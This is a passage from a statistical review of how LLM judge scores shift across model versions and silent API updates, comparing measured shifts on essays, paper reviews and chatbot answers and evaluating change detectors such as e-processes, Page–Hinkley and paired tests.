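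*Dynamic Generalized Linear Models and Bayesian Forecasting* (West, Harrison and Migon, 1985) solves part of this problem. It keeps the moving coefficients of the dynamic linear model but replaces the Gaussian observation distribution with one that suits the data, such as a binomial for counts of successes. In an example from *Dynamic GLMs* (Lopes, 2026), pollsters asked 66 people each week whether they remembered a television advertisement. The number who did follows a binomial distribution. The log-odds of remembering equal a level plus a coefficient times advertising expenditure, and the level and the coefficient both change by Gaussian steps.

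For a judge that passes or fails each answer, the anchors replace the 66 people and the human label replaces expenditure. An example with only a level shows how the update works.

1. **Prior.** The team expects the judge to pass 80% of its anchors, and its uncertainty is equivalent to having seen 125 earlier verdicts, 100 of them passes.
2. **Update.** The judge passes 32 of 50 anchors. Adding these gives 132 passes out of 175, so the estimated pass rate falls to 75%.
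3. **Forgetting.** Before the next round, a step variance of 0.01 in the log-odds widens the uncertainty. The 175 verdicts now count as about 132, with the pass rate unchanged.

The estimate always stays between 0 and 100%, and the noise shrinks automatically as the rate approaches either end. When there are several coefficients, the method of West and colleagues updates each one from the change in the log-odds, using an approximation based only on means, variances and covariances. The forecast distributions keep a standard form, so a team can still calculate the Bayes factors for the alarm.

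This model corrects the shape of the noise but still assumes the noise is independent. It gives all fifty anchors the same 80% chance of passing, so the number of passes has a binomial standard deviation of 2.8. But most anchors pass every time or fail every time. If verdicts changed between runs at the 4.9% rate that Ayyagari found for Gemini, the number of passes would vary across runs with a standard deviation of only 1.1. The model would then miss changes that are clear in the data, unless it included an item effect for each anchor.

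For scores with more than two values, the ordered logistic model can replace the binomial. The UK AI Security Institute has built a framework for judges around such models. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes Bayesian regressions in which the hidden score depends on the grader, the model that wrote the answer, the answer's length and the item. A term for each combination of grader and item serves the same purpose as the item effects above. The Institute's *LLM judges on trial* notes that the approach also covers pass/fail results and counts of mistakes. The examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, and its static models keep each grader's severity fixed over time.

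*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a calibration line. In its model, human and judge each have their own cutpoints, and the judge's hidden score is a slope times the human hidden score plus adjustments for features such as length. This is the observation equation moved to the hidden scale, where a uniform change in severity shifts every hidden score by the same amount. With six judges and two benchmarks, the model predicted human ratings better than the judges' raw outputs did. It too is static, and it needs the judge's probability of giving each score, which a team must get from the LLM's internal probabilities or estimate from repeated calls.

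One model for human raters already combines ordered scores with movement over time. In *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, Uto (2022) lets each rater's severity take a Gaussian step from one period to the next, with a separate step size estimated for each rater. In simulations, the average error of the severity estimates was 0.165, compared with 0.244 when the model treated the periods as unrelated, on a scale where examinees' ability has a standard deviation of 1. The advantage grew when only two raters scored each essay (0.277 against 0.401), as expected if the model uses information from neighbouring periods. Uto generated the scores from the proposed model, so these figures show its benefit when its assumptions hold.

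To track an LLM judge with Uto's model, a team would have to add human labels and item effects. The team would also have to give up the simple filter, because Uto fits the model by simulation, using all the periods at once. The model would still fit a sudden replacement of the judge poorly, because severity moves by Gaussian steps with a single step size for each rater.

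## Experiments that give the same items to successive judge versions

Researchers can test the observation equation with experiments on an unchanged judge. To test the state equation, they can give the same items to a judge and then to its successor, and check whether the offset and slope move by small Gaussian steps with an average of zero.

In almost all of these experiments, the researchers requested both versions by name. The results therefore show how much scores change when a provider replaces a judge, but not how often providers make such changes without announcing them.

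### Five version changes on the same essays

Sunkavalli had twelve LLM judges score the same 977 Portuguese essays. The judges included five pairs of versions. Four were steps within a model family, and the fifth went from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4. The table gives each version's average difference from the human scores, in points out of 1,000, with negative numbers for judges harsher than the human scorers. The last column gives the change in quadratically weighted kappa, a measure of agreement with the human scores that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

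| Version change | Gap before | Gap after | Shift | Change in agreement (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 | −56 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 | −189 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 | −147 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 | −23 | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | +30 | −40 | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

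(Two of the shifts differ by a point from the gaps because of rounding.)

Sunkavalli checked the shifts with a permutation test. If two versions scored alike, which one gave an essay the higher score would be random. Each round of the test therefore flips the sign of each essay's difference at random, recalculates the average shifts and records the largest. All five real shifts were beyond the 99th percentile of these largest values. Even the 19-point shift is far too big to be chance. The differences on single essays had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair of versions, so the standard error of the average shift over 977 essays is at most 3.3 points.

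The two Sonnet steps went in opposite directions, which fits the assumption that steps average zero. But the steps are substantial, with a root-mean-square size of 90 points, half the standard deviation of the human scores.

Before collecting data, Sunkavalli predicted that updates would shift severity but change agreement with humans by no more than 0.02. No pair met that condition, and agreement clearly changed in four of the five pairs. Agreement rose when the new version moved closer to the human average and fell when it moved away. The Llama pair went from 30 points too generous to 40 points too harsh, which left it about as far from the human average as before. A team that monitored only agreement could miss such a change.

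If a school re-scored the same essays after switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, the average would drop by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores. In Sunkavalli's simulation, calibrating each version separately on 100 human-scored essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average, though the correction in any one deployment could be off by up to about 13 points. This calibration doesn't require a dynamic model, but the school has to know when the version changed.

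All the requests went through one hosting platform, so each comparison covers the model and the platform's serving software together.

### Paper reviews in November 2026

In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. The models wrote their reviews between 8 and 15 November 2026, after the human reviewers had posted their first scores and before the conference had decided on any paper. Each model read the main text without the authors' names, filled in the conference's review form and gave a rating from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). The accept share is the proportion of papers rated 3 or 4.

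For the main test, Guo registered a criterion in advance and drew submissions at random. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, accepted 62% of 183 papers, and Opus 5.5, released in September, accepted 10% of the same papers. On 60 papers, the accept share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper moved from reject to accept in either comparison. About 24% of all first-round human reviews for the conference gave a 3 or 4, so both product lines went from more lenient than the human reviewers to more severe.

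Variation between runs was much smaller. When Guo ran the four models again on a separate set of 24 papers, each Opus version changed its verdict on one paper, Gemini 3.8 Flash on five and Gemini 4 Hydrogen on three. Guo also changed the prompt to tell both Opus versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted, but their accept shares on the 24 papers still differed by 79 points.

Guo also ran the intermediate Opus versions on these papers.

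| Opus version | Accept share | Change from the previous version, same papers |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 82% | |
| 4.7 | 46% | −36 |
| 4.8 | 54% | +8 |
| 5 | 17% | −38 |
| 5.5 | 12% | −4 |

A team that upgraded at every release would have seen two large drops and two changes too small to distinguish from zero with so few papers. A Gaussian with a single step size describes such a sequence badly, and a heavy-tailed distribution or a mixture of quiet and jump regimes would be better.

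These results also cast some doubt on the assumption that steps average zero. Guo made eleven comparisons between consecutive generations of Opus, GPT and Gemini models. In six of them, the newer model's accept share was at least 25 points lower, and in none was it more than 12 points higher. The comparisons are not independent, because three of the six large falls start from the same model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The pattern may also be specific to reviewing papers, since Sunkavalli's essay judges shifted in both directions.

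Part of the reason seems to be that newer models find more faults. Guo removed the scores from the written critiques and had each version rate its own and the other's. Replacing the earlier version's critiques with the later version's lowered the accept share by 35 points for Opus and 51 for Gemini, averaged over the two rating versions. After the critiques were rewritten in neutral language, those from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model judged that the paper's text supported more than 80% of the weaknesses from each version.

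Recalibration still increases agreement between versions. The two Opus versions agreed on about 46 of 56 papers when each accepted the 30% it ranked highest, compared with 32 when using their raw ratings.

The size of the shift depended heavily on the papers. The gap between Opus 4.6 and 5.5 was 68 points on the first set, 44 on a second set of 57 papers, and 14 on 21 older papers from ICLR 2026. The twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, so the four-point scale was pass/fail in practice. The older set had few papers near the boundary.

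### Shifts that differ by rubric and by item

Li measured how two changes to the judge affected its scores on about 1,500 chatbot answers and about 1,500 summaries. The first change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash. This was a deliberate swap between models from different tiers, although Li calls it a silent version bump. The second change kept Gemini 3.1 Pro but gave it a stricter scoring prompt, which told it to choose the lower score when torn between two. The table gives the average shift on a scale from 0 to 1 and the percentage of items whose score stayed exactly the same.

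| Items | Rubric | New model: shift | Same score | Stricter prompt: shift | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Helpfulness | +0.064 | 64% | −0.152 | 45% |
| Answers | Correctness | −0.008 | 70% | −0.120 | 55% |
| Answers | Coherence | +0.022 | 83% | −0.092 | 63% |
| Answers | Complexity | +0.050 | 73% | −0.043 | 78% |
| Answers | Verbosity | +0.072 | 63% | +0.025 | 71% |
| Summaries | Overall | +0.048 | 70% | −0.230 | 26% |
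| Summaries | Accuracy | +0.031 | 84% | −0.097 | 66% |
| Summaries | Coverage | +0.071 | 66% | −0.193 | 32% |
| Summaries | Coherence | +0.037 | 79% | −0.134 | 51% |

The new judge model was slightly more generous on eight of the nine rubrics, and by similar amounts on answers and summaries. A dynamic linear model with one shared step for all rubrics and a small extra step for each would fit these shifts fairly well. The stricter prompt's effects are harder to pool across rubrics because it lowered helpfulness scores by 0.152 but raised verbosity scores by 0.025, so a shared step would pull the verbosity estimate in the wrong direction.

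Prompt edits can move scores much further than this. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, ChatGPT scored the same eight saved outputs under three versions of the judge, and the average went from 0 to 8 to 10 out of 10. Eight outputs is a very small sample, but it is enough to detect a change that large.

Averages can also hide changes in individual scores. The average correctness score moved by only 0.008 with the new model, yet 30% of the answers received a different score. Some of those scores would also have changed if the old judge had been run a second time.

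Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, separated real changes from this kind of noise by asking GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 benchmark questions 50 times. They counted a question as changed only if the success rate differed significantly and by at least 20 percentage points. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average on an instruction-following benchmark fell by only 2.0 points, but 10.7% of the questions improved and 13.3% got worse. All nine of their comparisons showed both gains and losses. When they shuffled the version labels at random, almost no questions counted as changed.

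These models were answering questions, not grading, and Xu and Wu had picked benchmarks with many questions that the models got right only some of the time. Still, Sunkavalli's data suggest that judges behave similarly. If two versions had the same item effects, replication noise alone would give the differences between their three-run averages a standard deviation of about 35 points. If the item effects were unrelated, the figure would be about 91 points. The observed range of 47 to 104 points runs from versions that kept most of their item effects to versions that kept none. (This is a rough comparison because it uses variance components averaged over all the judges.)

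New item effects also make the shift harder to measure. Even if each version scored the same fifty anchors three times, the standard error of the estimated shift would be between 7 and 15 points.

### Changes in slope and in noise

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had judges score machine-learning research proposals whose strengths and flaws human reviewers had already assessed. They ran three pairs of open-weight models from frozen copies and later added two pairs available only through an API. The shifts below are in standard deviations of the judges' scores, and positive numbers mean the new version was more lenient. Separation is the gap between a judge's scores for sound and flawed proposals.

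| Version change | Shift on 48 anchors | Shift on a larger pool | Separation before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | +0.31 | +0.33 | 1.88, 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | −0.30 | −0.11 | 1.00, 3.92 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | +0.65 | +0.45 | 0.73, 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | −0.45 | −0.73 | 3.52, 3.11 |
| DeepSeek Flash to Pro | +0.42 | not measured | 1.78, 2.12 |

Gemma's average score on the pool hardly changed, and the 95% interval for its shift includes zero. But the new version was 0.80 standard deviations harsher on the weakest third of proposals, 0.20 more generous on the middle third and 0.43 more generous on the strongest. A local-level model of the average gap would have missed this change almost completely. Zhang and Yang correctly conclude that no single severity setting can represent such a change, but a calibration line can represent most of it, because a steeper slope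 lowers the scores of weak items and raises those of strong ones.

Even here, the line does not fit perfectly. Most of Gemma's change lies between the weakest and middle thirds (1.00 standard deviations), with much less between the middle and strongest (0.23), so the new relation is curved unless the groups are very unevenly spaced in quality.

When the slope changes, the average shift also depends on how good the anchor items are. This may be why Gemma's shift was nearly three times as large on the anchors as on the pool, since half of the anchors were proposals picked as clearly sound or clearly flawed. A team that corrects live scores by the average shift on its anchors could therefore overcorrect.

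Zhang and Yang also tried to convert old scores to new ones with a straight line fitted on 24 anchors, but this failed for both Qwen and Gemma. With at least 40 items drawn from the pool, the line typically recovered 76% to 81% of Qwen's average shift. It still usually failed for Gemma, but Gemma's average shift was so small that any percentage of it is unstable. Even when fitted to the whole pool, the line explained less than 8% of the variation between items in either pair. Converting old scores is harder than fitting a new calibration line, because the old judge's score is a poor guide to an item's quality if that judge compressed its scores. Still, the weak fit is consistent with the other evidence that much of a version change is specific to the item.

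Mistral's update is the most extreme case. The new version gave 93% of the pool the same score. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones, so it was still reading them. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, and the same version discriminated normally on code reviews.

In a dynamic linear model, a judge that gives almost every item the same score has a slope near zero and very little noise. A monitor that followed only the average gap might flag the shift towards leniency and adjust to it. The average would then be unusually steady because the scores barely vary, so a monitor that looks only for large forecast errors would report no problem.

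Smaller changes in noise are probably common. Among Sunkavalli's twelve judges, the variance between repeated scores of the same essay differed by a factor of about six. A noise variance *V* estimated on the old judge may therefore be badly wrong for the new one.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested four successive MiniMax models on tasks that included choosing the better of two answers. According to Zhang and Yang's summary of the results, no release was robustly more accurate than the one before it.

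### When a new judge recognises the anchors

An anchor's text and label are fixed, but a new judge may have been trained on them. If the judge has memorized that a paper won an award, its score for that paper may reflect the award instead of its own assessment. The gap on the anchors would then change even though the judge scored new items the same way as before.

Guo tested for this by giving models only the titles of 60 ICLR 2026 submissions that had already been accepted, rejected or withdrawn. Opus 4.6 recognised one. Opus 5.5 recognised 28, and correctly named the first author in all 27 cases where it gave one. It recognised none of 20 invented titles and only 2 of 30 papers still under review. A later judge version may therefore recognise public anchors that an earlier version did not.

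Familiarity did not clearly change the later model's verdicts. In its reviews of the decided papers, Opus 5.5 reported recognising 14 and accepted 5 of them, exactly the number expected from its acceptance rate on comparable papers. Opus 4.6 reported recognising 11 and accepted all of them, when about 5 acceptances would have been expected. These reports of recognition are unreliable, though, because Opus 4.6 also reported recognising 19 papers that first appeared online months after its release. It may have been more likely to report recognising papers it judged favourably.

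Zhang and Yang found a similar rise in recognition, from 12% of proposals for Qwen 3.5 to 29% for Qwen 3.6. The gap between judge versions was 0.155 standard deviations larger on recognised proposals. If recognition caused all of that difference, it would move the average over all proposals by about 0.04 standard deviations (0.29 × 0.155), compared with Qwen's total shift of about 0.3. The recognised proposals were also older and had higher human scores, so recognition may explain even less.

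On this evidence, recognition is a minor source of error for average severity, but it could matter more for individual anchors with well-known outcomes. Sunkavalli asked judges to continue essays from the first 150 words and found no sign of memorisation in any judge, although this test is weak. Anchors drawn from a team's own private data avoid most of the risk, as long as the provider doesn't train on its customers' requests. A team that must use public items could add some new ones at each version change and check whether the old and new anchors give the same shift.

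### Too few changes to estimate the step variance

Providers replace models quickly. Anthropic released the five Opus versions in Guo's study between February and September 2026, a total of four changes in about thirty weeks. A team that always used the newest version and scored its anchors weekly would have had seven or eight batches of scores per version.

At this pace, a smooth model is of little use. Suppose a version change typically shifts scores by 90 points, as in Sunkavalli's five pairs, and happens every seven or eight weeks. Spread evenly over the weeks, these changes give a step variance *W* of about 1,090 per week. With the invented judge's noise variance of 100, the steady gain is 0.92. The filter would rely almost entirely on the latest batch, and its estimate would have a standard deviation of 9.6 points, hardly better than the 10 points of a single batch without a model.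 A team that knew the dates of the changes could average all the batches since the last change, and after seven weeks that average would have a standard deviation of 3.8 points.

The team would also have trouble estimating *W*, because only the version changes carry much information about it. The table shows how precisely a team could estimate the typical jump size if it measured every jump without error and the jumps followed a Gaussian distribution with mean zero.

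| Jumps observed | 95% interval for the true size, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 5 | 0.62 to 2.5 |
| 7 | 0.66 to 2.0 |

Collecting seven jumps takes about a year when Opus releases are frequent. For Sunkavalli's five pairs, the estimated standard deviation of 90 points has an interval from 56 to 221 points, so the upper limit for the variance is about 15 times the lower limit. Those five pairs also come from three providers, and a team with one judge would need years to collect as many.

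A pinned judge makes the problem worse because it changes much less often. A year of readings without a change would give an estimate of *W* close to zero, so the filter would respond most slowly just when the provider replaced the model. Scoring more often doesn't help, because it adds readings but no jumps. A team can get a better prior for the size of a jump from other people's version comparisons, which suggest allowing for anything from almost no change to well over 100 points on a 1,000-point scale.

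A series of scores can end early because the judge becomes unavailable. Partway through Sunkavalli's study, the hosting platform withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 from accounts like Sunkavalli's, and every later request failed. As a result, the study has that judge's scores for the Portuguese essays but not for the English ones.

### Changes under an unchanged name

None of the shifts measured so far came from a silent update. To measure one that did, a team would need scores for the same items, under the same model name, from before and after the update.

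In an early example, *Large-Scale Study of Human Memory for Meaningful Narratives*, Georgiou, Can and colleagues (2024) had volunteers read a story and retell it, then asked GPT-4 which parts of the story each retelling contained. Three of the researchers scored 30 retellings by hand. They then calculated the share of people who recalled each part of the story, once from GPT-4's scores and once from the human scores, and correlated the two. The correlation was 0.89 for the model that OpenAI served as "gpt-4" on 23 May 2023 and 0.944 for the model served under the same name on 3 July.

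The name had probably come to refer to a newer snapshot. The July scores correlated at 0.99 with those from gpt-4-0613, a frozen version, whereas the May scores correlated with them at only 0.94. The change was an improvement, but even an announced change can affect a study that uses the name. A correlation cannot show whether GPT-4 had also become more generous or harsher. The case is more than three years old, and there appears to be no newer published example of a grader's scores changing on the same items under the same name.

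*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) provides newer evidence about how often the models themselves change. The researchers monitored 189 model endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x", asked for one token (a word or piece of a word) in reply, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to its most likely replies. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing changes, so the researchers flagged a change only when the averages in two neighbouring 24-hour windows differed by far more than usual.

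They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate varied widely by provider.

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |

All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which many companies host. OpenAI's own endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 per year. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

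At the average rate, a team with a pinned judge would collect about sixty weekly batches between changes and have a 42% chance of no change in a given year. But many of these changes may not matter for grading. In controlled tests, the method could detect a single step of further training, and one of the 37 changes was probably a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. Some may involve only the serving software, and *Silent Updates* (2026) counts such changes as silent updates only if they materially affect what users see. Nobody has yet measured how much changes like those Chauvin and colleagues detected move judge scores.

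Their method could still supply the date of a silent update, which is the information the dynamic linear model most needs. A team could check token probabilities every hour and raise the filter's state variance whenever the probabilities jump. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly checks on one endpoint would cost about 14 cents. However, only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities.

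## Trials of change detectors on re-scored anchors

Nobody has tried a dynamic linear model on jumps like these. But Li ran three other change detectors on re-scored anchors and Sunkavalli tested a fourth, and their trials give some evidence about how many re-scorings a team needs to detect a change in its judge.

Li's own detector, the e-process, works like a gambler who keeps betting that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the gambler will probably never get rich. So if the gambler gets rich, the judge has probably changed.

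### How the e-process works

Li rescales all judge scores and human labels to a range of 0 to 1. The test for a stricter judge then repeats these steps.

1. The software draws an anchor at random, gets a fresh score from the judge and subtracts the human label. It adds 1 to this gap and halves the result, so the rescaled gap *g* lies between 0 and 1. A value of 0.5 means that judge and label agree.
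2. It compares *g* with a baseline *q*, which is the original judge's average rescaled gap over the whole anchor set.
3. It chooses a bet λ from the earlier gaps alone. Li divides the average past deviation from the baseline by the average squared deviation, so the bet grows when gaps keep falling on the same side.
4. It multiplies the wealth, which starts at 1, by 1 + λ(*q* − *g*).
5. It raises an alarm if the wealth reaches a fixed threshold.

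A mirror-image process, with *g* − *q* in the fourth step, looks for a more lenient judge.

Suppose the judge initially scores 0.04 higher than the human raters on average, so that *q* is 0.52, and the current bet is 1. An anchor with a label of 0.75 gets a score of 0.50. Its rescaled gap is 0.375, which multiplies the wealth by 1.145. The next anchor has a label of 0.50 and gets a score of 0.75, which multiplies the wealth by 0.895. If the judge hasn't changed, these gains and losses balance on average.

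The threshold comes from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. A gambler who starts with 1 and plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. The detector tracks ten such gamblers, one for each of the two directions on each of the five rubrics. If the alarm goes off when any of them reaches 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the team keeps watching.

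The proof needs only that the wealth never falls below zero and that each bet multiplies it by 1 on average while the judge is unchanged. The first condition holds because *g* cannot exceed 1 and Li caps the bet at 1/(1 − *q*), so the largest possible gap can at most reduce the wealth to zero. The second holds as long as the average gap is still *q*, whatever the shape of the gaps' distribution and even if their variance changes. The guarantee therefore holds for a judge that returns only five different scores or usually hits the ceiling, although such a judge can mislead the Bayes-factor monitor.

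This safety makes detection slower. When *q* is near the middle, the largest bet is about 2, so if the judge has become stricter by *s*, the wealth grows by a factor of at most about 1 + *s* per re-scoring. Even without noise, reaching 100 takes about ln 100 / ln 1.25, or 21 re-scorings, for a shift of 0.25, and about 68 for a shift of 0.07.

### Deciding whether the system or the judge changed

Li runs the anchor process alongside a monitor of the chatbot itself. A cheap judge scores every live item, and the main judge scores a sample of them. The monitor has an e-process for each combination of rubric and topic, and it raises an alarm if the average score for any combination has fallen more than 0.05 below its normal level. Because the monitor relies on the main judge, it can also raise an alarm when that judge becomes stricter.

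The verdict depends on which alarm comes first and on a waiting period called the guard window.

- If neither alarm goes off, the verdict is that nothing changed.
- If the anchor alarm goes off before the system alarm, or within the guard window after it, the verdict is that the judge changed.
- If the system alarm goes off and the guard window passes without an anchor alarm, the verdict is that the system changed.

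When both the judge and the system have changed, the rule is meant to attribute the change to the judge. Li reasons that a team cannot trust a system alarm that rests on a changed judge. However, this means a real decline in the product stays hidden until the team has recalibrated.

### Three detectors on the same anchors

The trial used 1,498 chatbot answers from HelpSteer2 and 1,498 summaries of Reddit posts from TL;DR, both public collections with human ratings. Li simulated 60 streams of 1,200 items for each condition, with any change at item 300. The main setup had 200 anchors and re-scored one after every five live items, which gave 60 re-scorings before the change and 180 after it.

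Li tested the two judge changes described earlier (the slightly more lenient Gemini model and the stricter scoring prompt) and an artificial drop of 0.25 with added noise.

A rolling z-test, which Li calls the industry default, checks after every re-scoring whether the average gap in a recent window differs from the baseline at the 5% level. On streams where nothing changed, it raised a false alarm 75% of the time for the chatbot answers and 67% for the summaries. In the streams with a change, 16 and 10 of the 60 alarms, respectively, came before the change. A team would soon learn to ignore a test with so many false alarms. The test did catch the change in all the remaining streams, and it was fast. On the summaries, it detected the lenient model after a median of 34 re-scorings.

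Page–Hinkley adds up each reading's deviation from the running average, minus a small tolerance, and raises an alarm when the total rises more than a set threshold above its lowest point. It is closely related to the cusum in the Bayes-factor monitor, so its results are the closest thing to a trial of that monitor. Li used 60 separate streams to choose a threshold that gives a false-alarm rate of 10%.

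The table converts Li's median delays from live items to anchor re-scorings.

| Items | Judge change | E-process: detected | Delay | Page–Hinkley: detected | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Lenient model | 97% | 100 | 8% | 111 |
| Answers | Stricter prompt | 97% | 74 | 65% | 106 |
| Answers | Artificial drop | 97% | 24 | 100% | 59 |
| Summaries | Lenient model | 83% | 111 | 40% | 110 |
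| Summaries | Stricter prompt | 100% | 41 | 100% | 50 |
| Summaries | Artificial drop | 100% | 28 | 100% | 33 |

On unchanged streams, the e-process raised false alarms 3% of the time on both datasets, and Page–Hinkley 8% and 3% of the time. (The 97% is 58 of 60 streams. Elsewhere Li reports 60 of 60 for the lenient model, probably because two alarms came too early to count here.)

The e-process was clearly better on the subtle change and somewhat faster on most of the others. It detected the artificial drop in close to 21 re-scorings, the fewest it could need. But the comparison may be a little unfair to Page–Hinkley. Li describes tuning its threshold but not its tolerance, which determines the size of shift it detects best. With a smaller tolerance, it might have caught the lenient model more often.

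Tuned thresholds can also produce more false alarms on new data than intended. Li used two classical detectors to monitor the system instead of the judge, with thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate. On fresh streams, the rates were 12% for Page–Hinkley and 27% for Shiryaev–Roberts. A Bayes-factor threshold that a team tunes on its own limited history could be off in the same way. When Subasic and colleagues used Page–Hinkley to decide when a calibration method had seen enough labelled data, it sometimes stopped far too early and sometimes never stopped.

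All 60 streams in a condition draw on the same stored scores, so differences between them show how much chance affects detection of these particular changes. They provide little evidence of how well the detectors would work on the next version of a judge.

### Too few re-scorings

For the lenient model, detection depended heavily on the anchor budget.

| Anchors | Re-scoring rate | Re-scorings after the change | Detected, answers | Detected, summaries |
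|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 20 | 45 | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | 1 in 8 | 112 | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | 1 in 5 | 180 | 100% | 83% |

Li raised the number of anchors and the re-scoring rate together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The rate is probably what matters in this design, because the process updates on one gap at a time and adding anchors does not make the gaps arrive faster.

With a small re-scoring budget, the system monitor can raise its alarm before the anchor process does. After the artificial drop, the process with 50 anchors needed only 21 or 22 re-scorings, but at one re-scoring per 20 live items, these took more than 400 items. The system monitor, which used scores from the same changed judge, raised its alarm about 300 items earlier. As a result, Li's rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 to 50 of 60 streams of answers and 54 to 58 of 60 streams of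 summaries. With 200 anchors and one re-scoring per five live items, it made this mistake in none of 120 streams of answers and 6 of 120 streams of summaries.

A longer guard window also reduces false verdicts against the system. With the stricter prompt and the larger anchor budget, the rule wrongly blamed the system in 29 of 120 streams of answers when the window was 50 items, 18 when it was 150 and 10 when it was 300. For summaries, the counts were 5, 1 and 0. The longer window did not increase false verdicts against the judge, but the team has to wait longer before it can blame the system.

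A more powerful system monitor makes the problem worse. With a window of 50 items, the share of wrong verdicts on answers rose from 3% to 33% as Li moved from the weakest system monitor to the strongest. The lenient model never caused this mistake, but Li acknowledges that this is partly because the system monitor looks only for falling scores. Any anchor monitor, including a dynamic linear model, would face the same problem.

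The timing of the change may matter too. Li tested only changes that came after 60 quiet re-scorings. If the bet depends on an average over all past gaps, as the formula suggests, a long quiet period keeps the bet small when the judge changes. By a rough calculation, the stricter prompt that took 74 re-scorings to detect on answers would take about 220 after 1,000 quiet ones. Teams that pin their judge would often have a long quiet period before a change.

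### Whether the baseline is exact

Li states that the baseline has no error, because it is the exact average of the original judge's stored scores. This is true in the simulation because each judge version scored every item once and the streams reuse those scores, so an unchanged judge always gives an anchor the same score.

A real judge's scores vary from run to run. With the replication noise that Sunkavalli measured, a baseline from one pass over 200 anchors would typically be off by 3 points on the 1,000-point scale. An unchanged judge's later gaps would then average slightly above or below the baseline, giving the gambler a small edge. With that edge, the gambler's winnings would eventually grow large, so the 10% limit on false alarms would not hold indefinitely.

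In practice the edge is tiny because the gap between judge and human scores varies by about 160 points from essay to essay. Even with the best possible bets, it would take about 25,000 re-scorings for a 3-point error to cause a false alarm. A 6-point error, which is typical with 50 anchors, would take about 6,300. Both figures are far above the 240 re-scorings in Li's streams.

An error that all the anchors share would do more damage. If the judge were 10 points harsher than usual on the day of the baseline, the detector would raise a false alarm after about 2,400 re-scorings, and a larger anchor set would not help. A team can reduce this risk by spreading several baseline passes over different hours and days.

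It can also add a tolerance to the anchor process, so that the gap must move by more than, say, 0.01 before the bets become favourable. Li's system monitor has a slack of 0.05 for this reason, but the anchor process has none. A tolerance of 0.01 would be about three times the typical error with 200 anchors, and would delay detection of a shift of 0.07 by roughly a third.

### Comparing each anchor with itself

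Li's process compares every gap with the average over all anchors, so it has to treat the lasting differences between anchors as noise.

Sunkavalli's test removes them by pairing. The old and new versions each score the same essays three times, and a paired t-test checks whether the average difference is zero. With 20 essays, the test caught four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points between two Opus versions, with 99% power took about 100 essays. When the version had not changed, the test raised a false alarm 4% to 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

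Pairing can greatly reduce the number of essays needed. A test that treated the full 160 points of variation between essays as noise would need about 1,300 essays to detect the 19-point change with the same power.

Monitoring agreement with the human scores worked less well. At the same false-alarm rate, an agreement monitor with 20 essays detected the 133-point Sonnet change 77% of the time, and it could not show the direction or size of the change.

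The paired test, however, compares two known versions only once. A team that repeated it every week would have the same problem as with the z-test, so the team needs an e-process that uses pairing. This is easy to build by replacing the human label in the gap with the original judge's score for the same anchor. The paired gap still has fixed limits, and if the judge hasn't changed, its average over the anchors is still zero apart from the same small baseline error as before, so the false-alarm guarantee is as good as Li's.

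The next table shows roughly how many re-scorings are needed to raise an alarm on a single overall score, where the alarm threshold is 20. The estimates use Sunkavalli's noise figures and assume the best possible bets from the start.

| Fall in the judge's average, out of 1,000 | Without noise | Li's gap to the human label | Gap to the judge's own earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 points | 160 | 450 | 175 |
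| 133 points | 24 | 26 | 25 |

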